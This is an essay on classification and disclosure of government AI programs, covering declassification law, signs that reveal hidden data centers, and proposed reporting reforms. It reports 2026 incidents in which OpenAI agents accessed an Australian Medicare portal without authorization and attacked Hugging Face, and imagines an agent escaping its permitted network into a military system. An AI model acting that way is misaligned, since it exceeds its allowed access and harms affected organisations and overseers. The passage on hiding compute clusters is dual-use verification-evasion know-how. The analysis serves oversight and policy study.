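The Obama administration's order lets a few senior officials, including the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, set up special access programs, which limit access more tightly than the ordinary rules for Secret or Top Secret information. The official must find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the ordinary rules can't protect it, and must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. A program to build a model that can break into foreign networks would seem to qualify.

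Declassification review and the 25-year rule still apply to such programs, but fewer people can use them or carry them out. Officials with clearances may challenge the classification of information only if they have access to it, and reviewers without access can't approve a page for release. An agency can limit access at the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

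Nuclear weapons data are even harder to obtain. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official's decision. The act sets no expiry date for this secrecy, and an agency can cite the act under Exemption 3 in a FOIA suit. If the capability report also covered tests of whether the model could help design a warhead, those pages could stay secret long after 2052. A model's answer might also be born secret, even if a company asked the question on its own computers.

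*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research outside government. Certain agencies would get the power to classify this research to keep it from what the paper calls rogue actors. That would be a large change, because the government could then classify what a developer learns from testing its own model. A company's report of an accident might become secret before anyone outside heard of it. The paper accepts that any such scheme would have to survive a legal challenge.

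### Twenty-five years is a long time in AI

A 25-year limit makes some sense for a spy who may live another 40 years, but much less for a test score. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. They may well be wrong, but even at a slower pace, a score from 2027 would mean little to an enemy by 2032, when the military would presumably be using something else.

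Officials can take this into account because the order requires them to base the declassification date on how long the information will stay sensitive, and the date can be an event, such as the model's retirement. A careful official could write such an event into the classification guide, but one in a hurry would probably choose a long period for everything.

Some findings would stay sensitive for longer. A trick that makes one model ignore its limits might work on its successors, and a correct recipe for a nerve agent would still work years later. So the case for early release is stronger for scores than for the details of how a model fails. Disclosure also becomes less useful to the public over time. By the time a judge can safely order the release of the 2027 scores, the decision they might have influenced will be years in the past.

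### What would show anyway

A large AI program needs electricity, chips and buildings. Much of the research on detecting these comes from people who want governments to be able to verify an AI treaty. This research suggests that outsiders would notice a very large project but could easily miss a small one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts, which takes transmission lines that are visible from space. Such sites also give off enough heat that they generally have a distinctive thermal signature, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But a cluster of 1,000 H100s draws only about one megawatt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares this to the draw of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse,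 and finds nothing in the power use that would let an outside observer tell the cluster from such buildings. Programs that only test or adapt a company's model may not need a larger cluster.

A program's size also changes as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify* cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after five years the same computation would need roughly a tenth of the power. A program would therefore become easier to hide each year if it used a fixed amount of computing, but not if it tried to keep up with the leading companies.

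A secret program could also generate its own power. Reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The building itself would probably be relatively easy to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that an underwater site for 100,000 chips was feasible but very hard to maintain, and that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building was simpler. Equipment can arrive there in ordinary shipments, and staff can come and go without attracting attention. The National Reconnaissance Office similarly hid its headquarters behind a contractor's name, although that site contained only offices.

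Chip purchases are easier to trace, but mostly for officials. According to *An International Agreement*, even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. An inspector with legal powers could demand the sales records, whereas a reporter sees only a manufacturer's total revenue. The public might learn more from the companies that make the many other specialized components in data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that these suppliers' public statements could help reveal a hidden data center.

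Hiring would be noticeable if the program needed well-known researchers. Some would leave their companies, stop publishing and decline to say where they worked, and job advertisements would ask for both a clearance and experience in training models. Staff also talk, and *Mechanisms to Verify* lists leaks and whistleblowers among the verification methods that governments could use within a year.

The public would learn the least from budgets. A program costing a few billion dollars could go unnoticed in either of the two published intelligence totals, much as the cost of the NRO's headquarters did among the agency's running costs.

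Together, these signs could show that a program existed, about how much computing it had, and perhaps when it expanded. They would not help the public learn what is in the three invented documents. A satellite can photograph a data center's cooling equipment, but the image would look the same if an AI agent left its permitted network. If the program rented space in a commercial data center, satellite images might not show anything useful about it.

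### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

Two AI incidents in 2026 became public far sooner than any date in the table. In June, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and in July the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The access took place | Mid-July | June 19 |
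| Someone noticed | The same week (Hugging Face) | By August 12 (OpenAI) |
| The public learned of it | July 16 | September 24 |
| The public learned whose AI it was | July 21 | September 24 |
| The developer published an account | July 21, with a full report on August 26 | September 28 |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of the attack, when it still didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) named its own models as responsible five days later. The outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, published with OpenAI's full report, ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

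The Australian case took 97 days to become public. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12 but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about the case nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it in New York on September 24, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

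On November 23, 157 days after the incident, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for them. An American FOIA requester would probably wait more than ten times as long for classified emails, even with a lawsuit and a good lawyer.

These disclosures depended a good deal on the companies' choices. Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and the public presumably hasn't heard about all of them. The company also invited METR and Redwood to do their analysis and limited it to the events of July 7 to 13. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting law, which OpenAI told the inquiry it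 would welcome.

Still, nobody in either case was under a legal duty to keep quiet, as nearly everyone in a classified program would be. If the agent entered another military network, both the people who ran it and the people it harmed would have clearances, and the incident might never become public. If it entered a private company's network, the company could announce the intrusion, as Hugging Face did on July 16. But there might be no announcement like the one on July 21, and the company would be left looking for a criminal or a foreign government. The public would know that something had gone wrong but not why, as it did with the Waycross bomber in 1948.

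### Is the secrecy worth it?

Some writers on AI expect a secret government project and think there should be one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected one by 2027 or 2028. "The Project," Part IV of his *Situational Awareness*, compares the present to the years before the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Leo Szilard begged his colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret and they mocked him. Once most of them thought a bomb was possible, the government took over. Aschenbrenner expects a similar change of mind about AI as the evidence accumulates.

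*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case for security on competition with China. It considers Chinese laboratories genuine contenders even without espionage, so a project that let them steal its work would give away whatever lead it had. But it also calls for robust oversight of the project, warning that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". Cleared officials could provide some of that oversight, but the NRO's hidden billions give reason to doubt that they would provide enough.

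Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, which makes it an awkward model for defenders of secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would let key ideas leak, keeping rivals close behind. Ord was arguing against leaving AI safety research until just before the breakthrough, since the leader would have too little time for it. He wasn't arguing for publishing everything, and imperfect secrecy may still slow a rival, but the benefit is brief if the lead is short. The same review cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

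Other critics worry less about spies than about the people in charge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, asks whether the West should merge its efforts to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. Hadshar and Davidson call the answer very unclear but lean against merging because a single project could concentrate power. Their concern is centralization, which doesn't require secrecy, but secrecy would make the danger worse because there would be no rival company or informed public to object.

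*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem in private companies. When a company releases a model, users find its faults and complain, and the company often fixes them. When it uses the model only internally, that pressure disappears. A classified program would be in the same position permanently, and an employee who warned the public could go to prison. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a similar lesson from the July attack on his company, saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has a commercial interest in that view because Hugging Face makes its money from open AI, but he was also speaking from direct experience of an attack.

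Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are concerned with different kinds of information. The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights and for research that would let a rival catch up. The fear of losing outside checks is mostly about accidents and risk decisions, as the Manhattan Project illustrates. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe the project had moved incautiously fast largely because of inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project went ahead with the first nuclear test despite a small estimated risk of igniting the atmosphere.

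The invented risk memo rests on a similar estimate, that a rival country is close behind. *Safety Features* notes that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese progress in AI, and argues that a government project should spend heavily on assessing that progress accurately, partly with public information. Outside researchers could help check such an estimate, but only if they knew that a decision depended on it.

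## How could more be disclosed, and at what cost?

The government could disclose much more about secret programs without giving away what a rival most wants to know. Members of Congress have already drafted many of the necessary rules but passed few of them. The main drawbacks would be the time reviewers spend and some mistaken releases. Officials also predict damage to security, but nobody has publicly shown much damage in nuclear weapons, where the government has tried openness on a large scale.

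### Weighing the public interest

An American official who classifies a page must expect its release to cause damage, but doesn't have to consider what the public would gain. The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023* (2023), a bill by nine senators including three Republicans, would have let officials keep information secret only if the expected harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure. It would also have required them to consider whether release would help citizens hold the government to account, and to leave information unclassified if they were in significant doubt.

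This would strengthen the present ban on hiding mistakes, because a mistake would count in favor of release whatever the official's motive for withholding it. In the hypothetical risk memo, the public's interest in knowing who accepted the danger would also count.

The person doing the weighing would still work for the agency that holds the secret, though. The Pentagon's June proposal on unclassified records contains a similar balancing test, but according to the Reporters Committee, only the defense secretary would apply it, and the proposed exemption would also override state public records laws. The 2023 bill would at least have involved judges, because it rewrote Exemption 1 to cover records "properly classified" under the new act. But the new wording kept "or Executive order" as an alternative, so agencies would surely have argued that complying with the president's order was enough.

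The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform for Transparency Act of 2024*, by Gary Peters and John Cornyn, was more modest. It would have kept the main standard for classifying but let anyone request declassification of a properly classified record if the public interest outweighed the harm. It would also have created a faster track for urgent requests, which current programs badly need.

Neither bill passed. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the 2023 bill as dead on January 3, 2025, and the 2024 bill expired with the same Congress. Congress did pass most of a milder bill, the Sensible Classification Act, in the defense law of December 2023. According to Federal News Network, agencies must now process requests for classified records more than 25 years old unless the agency head explains to Congress why a record should stay secret. They also had to train staff and plan shared technology.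 Six months later, ten senators asked the White House budget office for a progress report, according to *Cornyn Leads Intel Committee Colleagues in Urging Biden Admin to Implement Declassification* (2024), from Senator John Cornyn's office.

No bill from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken up the whole subject again. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Harper urges Congress to build on the 2024 bill. She notes that nearly thirty years ago a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan recommended that Congress allow secrecy only where there was a "demonstrable need", and that Congress largely ignored the recommendation.

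### Deadlines and money

The appeals panel, ISCAP, exists only by presidential order. The *Transparency in Classification Act of 2021*, a bill by Senators Chris Murphy and Ron Wyden, would have established the panel in law and authorized $3 million for it. Agencies would have had three business days to hand over disputed records, and the panel would have had to publish a justification for each decision. LLRX later complained about the problems these two provisions address.

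At perhaps $200,000 a person, $3 million would pay for about 15 people. The whole government assigned 23 posts to ISCAP work in fiscal 2024, and the panel decides 14 appeals a year, so another 15 people could have made a real difference.

But the bill's new right of appeal was for people with access to classified information and members of Congress, not for historians. An agency would have had 120 days to decide a challenge. Read literally, the bill would have ended the challenger's time to appeal an agency's failure to respond properly after the same 120 days, so anyone who waited for the agency's full deadline to pass would have been too late. The bill never got out of committee.

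The 2024 bill would have made the panel's rulings binding on every agency, which ISOO has since tried to do by notice. It would also have let the National Declassification Center release old records at the National Archives if an agency took more than a year to review them. That would address delays over pages containing several agencies' information more directly than extra staff would.

Both bills tried to give declassification steady funding. The 2024 bill would have set a floor for declassification funding at 10 percent of what the president's budget proposed for classifying and safeguarding information. Harper wants a similar "declassification tax" that would also count the costs of clearances and secure rooms. The 2023 bill would have made each office within an agency pay into a declassification fund in proportion to the classified records it created. This design seems better because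 an office would pay less if it classified less, but agencies would first have to count their classified records, which they have done badly.

A ten percent floor would be roughly $1.8 billion a year, based on ISOO's last estimate of the cost of government secrecy, which was about $18 billion for fiscal 2017. On the same assumption about pay, employing the 1,384 people whose main job was declassification in fiscal 2024 would cost under $300 million.

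None of these bills would do much to make an AI test score from 2027 public. The 2024 bill would have ended secrecy at 50 years. The 2023 bill set a nominal limit of 25 years but would have opened historical records automatically only at 50, up from 25 now. A quicker fix is possible without a new law, because a classification guide under the current order could already declassify a model's scores two years after the model is retired, unless a senior official signed an extension.

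### Help for judges, and notice of accidents

The bills also would not have given judges any help reading classified records. Congress could pay for a small group of special masters with clearances to read samples and report to the judge, as a special master did in the Washington Post's suit. Keeping the group fixed would partly address the concern that every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

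A specialist court would be a more ambitious reform than special masters. Trenga's finding that experienced judges probe harder supports the idea, though it doesn't establish how such a court would rule. Judges who hear from the same agencies every week might also come to share their caution. Using special masters seems the safer experiment, since Congress could easily end it.

Neither change helps with an accident that nobody outside knows about. The war powers section of the 2021 bill is a useful model for such cases. Presidents must report to Congress after sending forces into hostilities, and the bill would have required an unclassified, public version of each report, with any secrets in a separate annex.

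A law could require the same for serious accidents in a classified AI program, perhaps within 180 days, the time the government has to review important surveillance court opinions. For the invented agent that entered a military network, a summary could give the month, the severity, whether anyone outside the government was affected and whether the program paused, but leave out how the agent got in. The agency's inspector general should have to confirm that the summary is fair, since an agency would be tempted to play down its own accident.

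### What the Energy Department gave away

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of openness because the law protects information about them more strictly than other secrets. On December 7, 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the United States had carried out 204 undisclosed nuclear tests. She also released figures on plutonium production and acknowledged that government-funded doctors had injected people with plutonium in the 1940s. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at The Albuquerque Tribune, had identified several of the 18 people the month before, after years of research.

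An advisory committee appointed by President Clinton reported in 1995 that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Its researchers found a 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, ordering secrecy for papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Such plain written evidence of a forbidden motive for secrecy is rare, and finding it took almost fifty years. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over 12 of the people injected.

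In 1998 Congress ordered a check of records that agencies had declassified in bulk, and reviewers found several thousand pages with nuclear weapons data that had been released by mistake. Those errors came mostly from hurried reviews of old files at other agencies, not from O'Leary's deliberate disclosures. Nobody has publicly traced a foreign weapon to the errors or the disclosures, though an intelligence agency that had done so might well keep it secret.

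The size of the nuclear stockpile is closer to what a report on AI might contain. In May 2010 the Pentagon announced that the United States had 5,113 warheads in September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The government then published the number for each year through 2017, when it was 3,822. In 2019 the Federation of American Scientists requested the next figure, and the government refused without giving a reason. The Biden administration published the missing numbers in October 2021, withheld later ones for a time, and published a figure of 3,748 in July 2024.

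During the gap, the Federation's analysts estimated the stockpile at about 3,800, within 2 percent of the numbers released later. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, so the refusal mainly kept an official figure from Americans. The gain from publishing was also modest. Britain announced a ceiling for its own stockpile a few weeks after the 2010 disclosure, but Russia and China did not follow. The episode shows that an administration can easily stop publishing a number that no law requires it to publish.

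### A yearly report on a classified AI program

Congress could require the same sort of annual report on AI that it requires on surveillance. Nobody seems to have proposed one for classified programs, but two existing requirements are similar. A 2025 California law, which covers private developers, requires a state office to publish anonymized annual summaries of the serious incidents that developers report to it, starting in 2027. The Pentagon must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but to congressional committees rather than the public.

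The table outlines what a report could include. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability that officials set in advance, and a waiver is permission to use a model that hasn't met a safety requirement.

| Count | What the public would learn | What a rival would learn | How to publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models evaluated | Whether testing keeps up with use | The rough scale of the effort | Exact total |
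| Thresholds crossed | Whether the dangers are growing | Which ability the government has, if the report lists types | One total, a year late |
| Incidents by severity | Whether accidents are becoming worse or more frequent | That systems fail, but not how | Exact totals, with definitions |
| Waivers granted | How often officials accept a known risk | Very little | Exact total, by rank of the official |
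| Test scores | How capable the models are | Where American models are strong or weak | Leave out |
| Computing power used | How fast the program is growing | The same | Leave out |

The number of waivers is probably the most valuable count to disclose. It reflects officials' decisions rather than the models' abilities, so it gives a rival almost nothing to use. If waivers rose from 2 to 30 in a year while the number of models stayed the same, members of Congress would know to ask why.

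The other counts can reveal too much when the numbers are small. If a program evaluates three models and reports that one threshold was crossed, a rival who knows the program's main purpose can guess the rest. Delaying publication by a year and combining the counts from all agencies both help. Broad ranges like the ones phone companies must use would hide the trend the report is meant to show.

A law would also have to protect the report. In August 2026 the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons tests (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon said that cuts to its independent testing office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. An AI report that the testing program compiled voluntarily would be even easier to cancel.

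### The objections

Rivals read disclosures, which is a decisive reason not to publish scores, weights or the way an agent broke into a network, but a much weaker reason to withhold yearly totals. The government has published surveillance figures since 2014 and, on and off, warhead totals since 2010, and it has not publicly shown that either caused harm. This evidence is limited because such harm can be hard to detect. AI also changes faster than a nuclear stockpile, so a threshold count could reveal something new in a way that the published total of 3,750 warheads did not.

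Totals can also mislead, as the FBI's untracked filter searches showed. An AI program could report few incidents because its staff had stopped logging them. The report should define each count and list what it leaves out, and an inspector general should compare a sample with the raw logs. These steps would not catch everything, but they would give the public a better idea of how far to trust the numbers.

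Answering a request takes staff time that could go to other records and mostly serves one person, while a published report serves everyone. An agency should need the report's counts to run the program anyway. Software may reduce the work of answering requests. In October the Pentagon began a pilot program that uses AI to manage classification, and in a memo it blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction", as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Any savings will remain uncertain until the Pentagon publishes the tool's error rate.

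Hurried mass releases also hurt people. A 2025 law forced the Justice Department to release millions of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to WKNO's *Second Epstein transparency bill heads to Trump after a unanimous Senate vote* (2026), survivors and lawmakers complained that the redactions left survivors' details visible but covered the names of possible accomplices. The department admitted to errors. Those files weren't mainly national security records, but a reviewer working against a deadline could expose an informant's name in the same way.

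The last objection is that officials who expect publication will write less down. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act, later called it a mistake partly for this reason. Researchers at University College London who studied the act's early years found little evidence that it had made officials keep poorer records, though what officials leave unwritten is hard to detect. For AI, Congress could reduce the temptation by making a waiver to use a model invalid unless the official has recorded the reasons for it.

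### Can the legal routes be repaired?

Harper and the senators behind these bills assume that better rules would produce better disclosure. The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more doubtful in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He argues that judges lack the knowledge to overrule officials on secrecy. Members of Congress can learn about secret programs, but they oversee them in secret, so voters can't tell a diligent overseer from one who approves everything.

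Sagar sees leaks as the remaining check, since they can expose wrongdoing when everyone with formal authority has failed. But a leaker may have misunderstood the program or be acting against a rival at work, and readers can rarely tell. He therefore accepts an unauthorized disclosure only if it reveals an abuse of power on clear evidence, goes no further than necessary and does no disproportionate harm to security. He also thinks the leaker should normally come forward by name.

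David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, is less inclined to see leaks as an outside check. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), he asks why the government has prosecuted so few leakers, and argues that senior officials benefit from a system in which they can leak too. If he is right, leaks will tend to favor stories that suit somebody powerful. In *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017), he argues that FOIA burdens ordinary agencies while barely affecting the security agencies. He would put more weight on requiring agencies to publish information without waiting for a request. A required annual AI report would fit that approach.

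The historical cases suggest that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Welsome's articles came out weeks before O'Leary's announcement, and Snowden's leak came before the surveillance reports. Those reports have outlasted the scandal because Congress required them by law. Legal routes may depend on an occasional leak to get started, but a leak alone doesn't produce annual figures.

Elected overseers can do more than Sagar's argument might suggest if they choose to. Congress has the final say under some declassification procedures (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The intelligence committees can also vote to release secrets themselves, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The House committee voted in 2018 to release a memo on the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but the president also wanted it released.

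Congress can also order the release of everything on one subject. On December 2, 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a second Epstein bill, a day after the House passed it 419 to 4. The bill would let survivors and state attorneys sue over withheld or mishandled files. The president had not said by then whether he would sign it. In 2023 Congress unanimously ordered the declassification of intelligence on the origins of Covid-19, but many members were dissatisfied with the short report that followed. BillTrack50 (2025) lists a new bill that would give agencies 180 days for a wider review. Laws like these depend on voters already caring about the subject, and they wouldn't already care about a secret AI accident.

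Overseers may also be losing some access. In May, Wyden voted against the intelligence bill for 2027, calling it a "dramatic retreat for congressional oversight", according to Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026). He objected that it dropped whistleblower protections that earlier versions had included for years. This is the view of one senator, who is among the most persistent critics of secrecy. But President Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks for information about their work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. That instruction could affect Congress's questions to AI companies that work for the government.

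Waiving secrecy penalties for insiders might give them an option between leaking and staying silent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Offers ‘Targeted Legal Relief’ for UAP Whistleblowers* reports that in September the Pentagon suspended the penalties in its secrecy agreements for people who tell a special team what they know about unidentified objects in the sky. The team had already published 375 files. The waiver covers only reports to the team, which the Pentagon leads, and does not help anyone who has already suffered retaliation. A similar waiver for classified AI programs would be more useful if it also covered reports to an inspector general or a committee of Congress, because the program's own managers may have accepted the risk being reported.
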